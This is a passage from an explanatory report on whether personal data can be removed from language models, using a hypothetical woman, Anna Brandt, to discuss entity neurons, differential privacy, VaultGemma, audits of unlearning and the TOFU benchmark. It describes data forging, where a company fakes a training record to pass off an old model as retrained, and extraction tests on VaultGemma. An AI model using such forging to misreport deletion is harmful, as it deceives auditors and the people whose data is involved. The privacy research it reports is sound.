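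Yona and colleagues ran this search for 200 popular entities, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights. The search covered all 28 of the model's layers, and for 99 percent of the entities the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which the early layers assemble the identity.

A high score alone is weak evidence, because one of the model's roughly 530,000 neurons will always score highest. The team also used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make the result for any single entity unstable. Two experiments in which they changed the activity of the candidate neurons provide stronger evidence.

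In the first test, they suppressed a neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3, at which point its effect is reversed and tripled. The candidate for Barack Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. As they suppressed it, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale whose baseline is the model's answers for unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996, and the model could still write fluently. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test because suppressing them substantially reduced recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model.

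The second experiment tested whether activating a cell could bring knowledge back when the name was missing. The team replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at X to the average for all entities, which marks X as an entity without identifying it, and then activated a cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The test covered 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. With the matching cell, it answered 63.3 percent of them. With another entity's cell, or with the average vector alone, it answered 1.8 percent.

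One cell was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this test, and using up to five cells added only one more entity. The 63.3 percent may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several activation strengths for each entity and reported the best result. But that alone can hardly explain such a large gap.

The neurons also respond to more than one form of a name. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of Obama's name. It also found a shared neuron for "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another for "Paris" written in different scripts.

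### People, shared cells and other models

The results are weaker for people than for places. Of the 82 locations, 56 passed the suppression test, compared with 26 of the 48 people. The cells for George Washington, Elizabeth II and Muhammad Ali all failed. The 48 also include gods and legends such as Thor and King Arthur, and many of the others died long ago, so the study covers only a few living people with data rights.

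Some entities also share a neuron. Helen of Troy has the same top neuron as Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid has the same one as Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word. If a neuron responded to "Brandt" in this way, suppressing it to protect Anna could also damage what the model holds about Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor. The robustness to misspellings and different scripts suggests that these neurons don't simply respond to a string of letters, but it doesn't rule out such overlaps.

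When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned into an assistant, the top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities. Models from other developers gave much weaker results. In the table, a neuron passes the injection test if activating it restores at least 30 percent of the answer probability that the real name would produce and clearly beats the controls.

| Model | Candidate cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, cells that also passed injection |
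|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Qwen may be unusual. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT-type models recall facts mainly through early MLPs, while Qwen models rely more on attention. This seems to conflict with the fact that Qwen has the clearest entity cells, which are MLP neurons. Both findings could be true if a neuron identifies the person and attention retrieves most of the facts, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

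None of this applies readily to Anna, who isn't well known. If the model represents her at all, it probably does so with a combination of neurons that it also uses for other names.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models also have internal signals for whether a name is familiar, regardless of whose it is. Ferrando and colleagues found them with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break a model's vectors into a few components from a large dictionary. These components, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

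One feature responded almost only to known names and another almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. The clearest such features were in the middle layers. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. The team also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name feature responded to them more often, as expected.

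These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the one for unknown names in the 2-billion-weight assistant, it declined almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the one for known names, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss before the change. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature for unknown names appears to work by reducing how much later layers attend to the name. The model then fails to retrieve the facts, although they are still in its weights.

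A commercial model seems to have a similar mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network with 30 million interpretable features. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declines questions about unfamiliar subjects by default, and that circuits for known entities override this. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a fictional person, until the researchers artificially activated these circuits, and then it made up an answer. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other refusals may work differently.

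An auditor could use these features to check whether Anna's name is familiar to the model without guessing which question would make it mention the fraud charge. A strong response to her name would be a reason to look further, but a weak one wouldn't prove that the model holds no information about her, since researchers calibrated the features on entities that the model could either describe or not describe at all. Removing the facts while leaving the name familiar is also risky, because the model might treat Anna as familiar and invent a past for her.

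### How the training text affects storage

Anna appears in few documents. The closest evidence to her case comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested the models on the other half. Because the researchers controlled all the text, a correct answer about someone in the second half had to come from that person's biography.

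When each person had only one biography, always with the facts in the same order, a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

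To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read nearly all the facts as soon as the name had appeared. When it had trained on only one, they could read the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the text named it. The model had tied the employer to the birthday, city, university and subject that came before it, and hardly to the person's name.

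Verbatim copies and rewordings may therefore have different effects. If twenty sites copied the newspaper report word for word, the model might recite it but still fail to answer a direct question about whether Anna had been in trouble with the law. With a few reports in different words, the model might answer that question without being able to recite any of the reports. The model is more likely to associate Anna with her profession, which several of the twelve documents mention in different ways, than with the charge, which only one mentions.

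In a further experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, as stand-ins for celebrities. Accuracy for the people with one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the text about them was the same. With more natural biographies, written by a language model, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Adding general text instead of biographies didn't have this effect. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach these kinds of facts to names. Real training collections contain many differently worded reports about celebrities in court, so a model could learn from them to attach a charge to a name, and then do the same for Anna after seeing a single report.

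These models were tiny, and each biography appeared hundreds of times in their training, far more often than a local news story would in a commercial model's. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites evidence that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge much as large models do. The experiments are good evidence that wording affects where a model stores a fact, but they don't show how likely a large model is to have stored the charge against Anna.

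### Facts that work in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, an effect known as the reversal curse. It might complete "Anna Brandt's business partner is" correctly but fail when someone gives it the partner's name and asks for Anna's.

Meng and colleagues found the same asymmetry when editing a model. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The biography experiments suggest that this happens because models learn by predicting what comes next, so they can tie a fact to whatever usually precedes it. When a person's employer always came before the city where they worked, the model linked the city mainly to the employer and only weakly to the person.

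The direction matters for Anna because a headline such as "Fraud charge against physiotherapist Anna Brandt" puts the charge before her name. From that, a model might learn to produce her name when asked which local physiotherapist faced a fraud charge. An edit keyed to "Anna Brandt" would probably leave this link intact, and a test that only asked questions containing her name would probably miss it.

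### Removing access or removing facts

The evidence best fits the view that a model recognizes a famous person's name in a small part of the network but spreads the facts about that person more widely. Suppressing one neuron can cut off most of what Qwen2.5-7B recalls about Obama. But many early MLPs and scores of attention heads contribute to factual recall, and edits succeed at nearly every layer. Yona and colleagues also interpret their cells as access points to facts distributed across the network.

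If a minister asked for erasure and had a clean entity cell, the company could set that neuron's output permanently to zero. This would be easy, and unlike a filter in the company's product, it would still work after someone downloaded the weights. But it would cut off access to the facts without removing them. Yona and colleagues only changed the activations while the model was running, and could reverse the change at any time. Their injection experiment also retrieved facts about people whose names weren't in the prompt. Someone with the altered weights might do the same by supplying the missing signal, or reach the facts through a description such as "the 44th president".

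Removing the facts themselves would take many separate edits. The company would need a list of everything the model holds about Anna, in both directions, and, if it used ROME, a replacement for each item. It would have to make the edits without damaging what the model holds about other people called Brandt. It couldn't rely on tracing to find which layers to edit. The early layers may not be the right target, because tests of ERUF, a method for making models unlearn real people, found that signals specific to a person separate best in the middle to late layers. That doesn't rule out the early layers, though, since signals that are easy to tell apart in one layer can still depend on weights in an earlier one.

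The charge might also be tied to the wording of the newspaper report and only weakly to Anna's name, as in the experiments with single biographies. Edits aimed at her name could then keep the charge out of every answer about her, while the model could still continue the report from its first sentence.

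## Formal definitions of deletion and what they guarantee

To judge when a method that edits a model's weights has done enough, computer scientists have defined deletion mathematically, using the retrained reference model as the standard. With these definitions, we can state exactly what a company would be promising if it told Anna Brandt that it had deleted her twelve documents.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

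Training starts from random weights and shuffles the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Retraining without Anna's documents therefore defines a probability distribution over the models it could produce, rather than a single correct model.

Let *D* be all the training documents, *U* the ones to delete, and *D∖U* the rest. The training procedure *A* produced the current model, *A(D)*. The unlearning procedure *M* takes *A(D)*, *D* and *U* and produces a new model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines exact unlearning to mean that *M(A(D), D, U)* has the same distribution as *A(D∖U)*. Someone who received only the finished model could not tell whether it came from unlearning *U* or from training on *D∖U* alone.

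Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. For every set *S* of possible models, it requires:

P[M(A(D), D, U) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D∖U) is in S] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped.

For example, let *S* be all the models that complete "Anna Brandt was charged with" with "fraud", and suppose that retraining without her documents would produce such a model 1 percent of the time. The first number, ε (epsilon), limits how much more likely unlearning can make this outcome. The limit is a factor of *e*^ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.11. The second number, δ (delta), is a small extra probability that covers cases where the factor doesn't hold. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, unlearning can produce a model in *S* at most about 1.2 percent of the time. If both numbers are zero, unlearning is exact.

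The guarantee is always relative to retraining. If half of all retrained models would complete the sentence with "fraud", perhaps because fraud is a common charge, half of the unlearned models may do so too.

Bogen and colleagues point out that proofs of approximate unlearning rely on assumptions that real systems don't always meet. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and the fine-tuning methods they usually try on language models have no proven ε.

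### Splitting the training data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to achieve exact unlearning with less computation. The company splits its documents into shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers. Each document affects only one model, so only that model needs retraining after a deletion. The company also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition.

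Suppose the company has 2 million documents in 20 shards of 100,000, each divided into four slices. It trains each shard's model first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If every stage makes one pass over its slices, that takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 slice-passes per model, or 200 for all 20 models. The report about Anna is in the third slice of one shard. To delete the report, the company restores the weights it saved before adding that slice and repeats the last two stages without it. This takes 3 + 4 = 7 slice-passes, or 3.5 percent of the original work.

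But Anna wants all twelve documents deleted. If they are scattered at random, they will fall into about nine of the 20 shards on average, so the company will have to retrain nearly half of its models, at least partly. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this among the limitations of SISA. Putting all of Anna's documents in one shard would avoid the problem, but the company would have to sort its training data by person first.

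Companies would also have to adopt SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, which nobody can now make compatible with such methods. Each model in the scheme also learns from only a fraction of the data, which *CodeUnlearn* (2024) warns can make the models worse at generalizing. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs help from other techniques on complex ones. Language models may be especially affected because they seem to learn facts best from several differently worded texts, and SISA could scatter those texts across shards.

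Combining the models' answers is also awkward. SISA originally used a majority vote, which works for choosing between labels such as "cat" and "dog". *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the vote for most of the database tasks it covers. Models that generate text could average their probabilities for the next token, but the company would then have to run all 20 models for every token.

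For these reasons, researchers have used SISA-type methods for language models mostly in fine-tuning, according to Qiu and colleagues. Some versions save a lot of storage by training and storing only small components added to an existing model. These methods could delete a document that the company used for fine-tuning, but Anna's documents were in the original training collection.

### Differential privacy

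A company could instead train its model so that no single document has much influence in the first place. This is the idea of differential privacy. Its definition looks like the one for approximate unlearning, but it compares two ordinary training runs, one on *D* and one on *D′*, which lacks a single unit of data such as one document:

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) is in S] + δ

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, and in both directions. If ε is small, the company's model is already close to one that never saw the document, so deleting the document would achieve little. The guarantee also covers any later use of the model, including asking it questions. No computation on the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing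 invariance.

In practice, the training software calculates how each piece of text would change the weights, shrinks any change larger than a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of any one piece. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes learning harder.

At an ε of 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without the newspaper report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning fraud in answer to some question about Anna, training on the report could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ. This limit is meaningful if the report is the only document about her.

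If a person appears in several documents, the factors multiply. Removing each document can change a probability by a factor of up to e², so removing all twelve of Anna's documents can change it by a factor of up to e²⁴, or about 26 billion. An outcome with a 1 in 26 billion chance without her documents could be certain with them. An ε of 2 per document therefore gives Anna an ε of 24, which is almost no guarantee.

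This is a worst-case limit. A company could often prove a tighter one for its own training procedure, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. But the differential privacy guarantee no longer protects her, and it is even weaker for a minister who appears in thousands of documents.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, was the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 9 billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together.

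Google also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times in the worst case, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Anna's twelve documents could therefore take up 84 sequences even if each fit in one, which would give an ε of 168. Most sources had fewer than three copies of a document. But even with exactly twelve sequences, the general rule also raises δ to about 0.46, so the guarantee would allow close to an even chance of failure in addition to the factor of 26 billion.

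In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee informally in the same way. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model essentially hasn't learned it, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better where a company knows which data belongs to whom, but web text isn't sorted by person. VaultGemma would therefore keep the charge against Anna fairly private, since it appears in a single report, but not her profession, which is mentioned repeatedly.

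Tests of memorization fit this explanation. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead tested passages that occurred at least five times in the Pile, the public dataset used in earlier extraction studies. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model trained without differential privacy. This doesn't break the guarantee, which never covered repeated passages, but "no detectable memorization" could mislead someone whose details are on many sites.

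Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 attempts, the output matched a real person. They acknowledge that this does not prove memorization, and with names like Mark Brown some matches may be coincidences.

This protection makes the model much weaker. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma and several other models write Wikipedia-style articles, then used another language model to check each claim against the real article. The table combines their results with those from Google's own tests. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text.

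| Percent correct | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many weights, also did much better on both sets of articles. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before any of the articles existed.

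VaultGemma also generated false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. If a company used differential privacy to keep the charge out of its model, the model might therefore generate false claims about Anna.

They also tested how often a fact must recur before a privately trained model learns it, by training GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none even at that rate. These numbers don't carry over directly to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at an ε of 2. This is probably because VaultGemma trained on about half a million sequences at a time, which makes the noise smaller relative to what the model learns.

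No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared in 2026. In June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for fine-tuning models on a company's own data. That can protect the customers in the fine-tuning data, but not people whose details the model memorized earlier. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

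### Limits of the retraining standard

Even full retraining, which meets the exact definition by construction, can disappoint the person who asked for it.

The remaining documents may imply the deleted fact. Suppose the company deletes the newspaper report but misses the minutes of a physiotherapists' association, which mention "the dropped fraud case against our colleague on Market Street". A retrained model could connect the minutes with her practice's address and infer the charge. Bogen and colleagues give a real example from image generation. CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can draw Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of the character.

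Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. Researchers first saw this in image classifiers and called it the privacy onion effect. When they removed the training images that were easiest to identify through privacy attacks and retrained, previously safe images became easy to identify, like the next layer of an onion. This probably happens because records are exposed when they stand out, and removing the most unusual ones makes others stand out more.

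*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models. Removing some personal details from the training data could cause a model to memorize others. Adding details could also increase the memorization of other people's details, by up to about 7.5 times in the experiments. So a company that honored Anna's request could make another Brandt's email address easier to extract. If that person then asked for erasure, the same could happen to someone else.

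Deletion can also reveal the deleted data to someone who compares the model before and after. For example, if the average salary of 100 people is €40,000, and the average of the remaining 99 after one person's deletion is €39,800, someone who knows both averages can work out that the deleted person earned 100 × 40,000 − 99 × 39,800 = €59,800. Either average alone would not be enough.

Someone with the versions of a language model from before and after a deletion could compare the probability each gives to a sentence about Anna. If "Anna Brandt was charged with fraud" had become a thousand times less likely while similar sentences about other people had barely changed, they could guess what she had wanted removed. The deleted sentence stands out less after full retraining, which randomly changes many other probabilities, than after a small edit to the old weights, which leaves most of them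 the same. The definitions of unlearning don't prevent this because they describe only the new model. The risk is greatest with open models, since people who downloaded the old version can keep it.

### Why the weights can't prove deletion

Suppose the company tells Anna that it has retrained its model without her documents. She might want an independent expert to confirm this by examining the new weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that examining the weights could not prove that the company had retrained the model without her documents.

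In the simplest case, two websites carry identical copies of the newspaper report and the model trains on only one. The weights would be the same whichever copy it was. Thudi and colleagues extend this to different documents that have the same effect on the weights. Training changes the weights one batch of examples at a time, by the average of the changes computed for each example. A different batch, without the report, might give almost the same average. In what Thudi and colleagues call forging, the company could then keep its old model and produce a training record in which that batch replaces the original one.

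Large batches make forging easier. If the effects of single examples have variance σ², the average over a batch of *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*. The chance that the average lies more than *r* from its expected value is at most σ²/(*b* × *r*²), so the averages of different batches get closer to each other as *b* grows. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found replacements that reproduced a training step with an error of about one in a million.

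They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and can't be determined from the weights, so an auditor would have to check what the company did. This is a strong objection to methods that claim success because the new weights are close to those of a retrained model. It is weaker against the definitions with ε and δ, which already describe procedures, though an auditor would still need to verify that the company had followed them.

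Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that an auditor could catch existing forgeries. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights because of rounding. They measured these differences for several types of network and found that the errors from forged batches were often orders of magnitude larger. They also cite Baluta and colleagues, who argue that an auditor with the original hardware and software should accept no error, and proved that existing methods can't forge a step without error. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid training examples may be infeasible even for very simple models.

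This reply makes complete training records more trustworthy, but it doesn't make an audit of the final weights reliable. The company would have to save the weights throughout training and give the auditor those weights, the training data and enough computing power to repeat the steps. Cryptography might make this less intrusive. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system that lets a company prove it carried out an unlearning procedure without showing the auditor the data, and that defends against two known kinds of forging. Even a perfect proof would cover only the documents on the company's list, so Anna couldn't learn from it whether the company had found all twelve.

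Statistical tests are another option. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a Google test of whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. Google has not yet validated it on language models, according to *Machine unlearning* (Nachez). *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) offers a test that can disprove a claim of unlearning, and reports trials on images and on Shakespeare's text. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a better test might still find a difference.

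### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues make the more basic objection that the formal definitions cover only removal, which means that certain training data have no influence on the weights. Most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression, which only keeps certain content out of the outputs. They consider suppression closer to alignment, the training that steers a model toward acceptable behavior.

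Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a training set and suppressing it in a model's outputs can't substitute for each other. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of its training set, an output filter probably won't satisfy it. Suppression is closer to what the EU's Court of Justice required of Google in 2019, which was to hide certain search results within the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues suggest judging suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards, and they expect it always to be imperfect.

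Qiu and colleagues accept that outsiders can't compare a large language model with a retrained one, so their more practical goal is for the model to no longer retain the content to be forgotten but keep everything else. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* replaces the comparison with a condition on the model's outputs that auditors can test statistically. It includes a proof that a model that meets this condition and remains useful enough also satisfies approximate unlearning, so the right kind of evidence about outputs can establish removal in that setting. Applying this to a chatbot would be difficult, because it can produce an enormous range of outputs and an auditor can sample only a few.

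A privacy consultant who blogs as Ted thinks companies should pursue both goals even though neither is fully achievable. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, his response to Germany's federal data protection authority, he argues that no robust guarantee is possible for a model trained on the whole web, because software can't reliably tell which text is personal data. But a company could still filter a person's data out of future training runs, for example by keyword. In the meantime, it could train its current model to treat someone who has asked for erasure like someone who never appeared in the training data. The model would then respond to questions about Anna as one retrained without her twelve documents should, although those documents would still have shaped its weights.

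## Unlearning experiments with invented people

A retrained reference model usually costs too much to build, so researchers test unlearning on invented people. They write profiles of people who don't exist, fine-tune a small open model on all of them, and then try to make it forget a few. These people appear nowhere else in the model's training data, so the researchers know exactly which sentences its knowledge of them came from. They can also make a retrained reference model with only a short round of fine-tuning, by training a fresh copy of the original model on every profile except those few.

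### The TOFU benchmark

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the best-known unlearning test with invented people, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had in mind private individuals, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They expect most erasure requests to concern people who rarely appear in the training data, and they doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president.

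GPT-4 wrote the profiles of 200 invented authors. In a first attempt with 50 authors, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". For the final version, the researchers therefore chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and supplied words for the titles. Each profile consists of 20 question-and-answer pairs, 4,000 in all.

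The team fine-tuned two open models, Llama-2-7B (7 billion weights) and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. To check what the models had learned, they used ROUGE-L, which here measures how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting score was above zero probably because an answer can repeat the author's name and half the question without containing the fact.

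The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the total. The other authors form the retain set. Two more sets of questions, about real authors and about the world in general, test how far any damage extends beyond the invented authors.

### The truth ratio and forget quality

A model that no longer gives the right answer may still hold the fact, so TOFU compares probabilities. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a reworded version of the right answer and five wrong answers that follow the same pattern. The truth ratio is:

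R = [average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)] / P(reworded right answer)^(1/length)

*P* is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, given the question, and the length is the number of tokens in the answer. Taking the root turns *P* into a typical probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. Suppose the reworded right answer has 10 tokens and a total probability of 0.006, the tenth root of which is about 0.60. If the corresponding figures for the five wrong answers are 0.30, 0.36, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.27, their average is 0.30, and the truth ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. A reference model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give the right answer 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.38 on average, for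 a ratio of 0.95. Unlearning should therefore raise the ratio from 0.5 to about 0.95 and no further. At a ratio of 5, the right answer would be far less probable relative to the wrong ones than it is in the reference model, which would reveal the deletion.

The benchmark calculates this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two collections of ratios. It measures the share of each model's ratios that lies below a value *x*, and *D* is the largest difference between the two shares at any *x*. TOFU's forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a *D* at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution.

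In most research, scientists hope for a low p-value. Here they hope for a high one, because it means that the test can't tell the unlearned model from the reference model. Below the usual threshold of 0.05, the method has failed. But a p-value of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model has forgotten 90 percent of anything, and it doesn't prove that the two models are alike. With *n* questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out to:

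p ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

If *D* is 0.2, the 40 questions about two authors give a p-value of about 0.40, which passes easily. For the same gap, the 400 questions about 20 authors give a p-value of about 0.0000002. A pass with two authors is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass with 20.

A model can also fail the test when it has nothing to forget. Maini and colleagues tested a Llama-2-7B that had never seen any of the 200 authors, and the p-value for the 20-author forget set was only 0.0031. The two models probably differed because the reference model had learned from the other 180 authors how such answers usually read.

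High forget quality is easy to achieve by breaking the model, since a model that writes gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, although one with random weights clearly failed. TOFU therefore also reports model utility, which is based on three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors and world facts. Each set is scored on the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which falls steeply if any one of them is low. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

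### Five training methods

The methods researchers usually test on TOFU differ mainly in their loss, the number that training minimizes. Ordinary training uses the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the right answers, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. L(F) is this average on the forget set, and L(R) is the average on the retain set.

Gradient ascent minimizes −L(F), so it makes the right answers about the forgotten people less and less probable. This loss has no lower limit, because −log *p* can rise indefinitely. When a token's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, for example, −log *p* rises from 4.6 to 9.2. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent can keep making full-strength updates on answers the model has already forgotten. On TOFU, forget quality improved briefly and then dropped, while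 utility fell quickly to zero, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds the retain set and minimizes −L(F) + L(R). Each time it makes the model worse on an answer about a forgotten author, it also trains on an answer about someone else. This limits the damage to what the model knows about other people, but −L(F) still has no lower limit.

Refusal training replaces each answer in the forget set with one of 100 phrases such as "I'm not sure" and minimizes L(R) + L(F with refusals). It doesn't use gradient ascent, and the model keeps writing normal sentences instead of gibberish. However, the loss doesn't directly penalize the right answer, which can remain only slightly less probable than the refusal.

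Negative preference optimization, or NPO, gives gradient ascent a brake. Zhang and colleagues started from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and dropped the better ones. Let *r* be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is:

(2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

β (beta) sets how soon the brake takes effect. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start *r* is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β at 1, once an answer has become a hundredth as likely as before, the factor is about 0.02 and the update is almost zero. As β approaches zero, the brake disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially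 more slowly than gradient ascent. But *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

NPO's brake depends on how far an answer has fallen, and not on how probable it still is. Suppose one answer started at a probability of 0.9 and another at 0.009. After both have become a hundredth as likely, NPO brakes equally on both, although the first is still a hundred times more probable than the second. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) blames NPO's reliance on the original model for limiting how well it unlearns, and proposes SimNPO, which drops the comparison. In the form that *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives, its loss amounts to:

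(2/β) × average of log(1 + e^(βs + γ))

Here *s* is the answer's average log-probability per token, and γ (gamma) is a fixed margin. The brake now depends on the answer's probability, adjusted for its length.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 worked: gradient ascent, gradient difference, refusal training, and a variant that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. With two authors to forget, forget quality on Llama never rose above 0.01. With 10 or 20 authors, some versions reached a high forget quality, but those models were unusable. After two passes over the forget set, one answered a question about an author's career by repeating the word "running".

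When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove ten invented authors from Llama, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and its answers about the world barely changed. They also warn that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama's life incorrectly.

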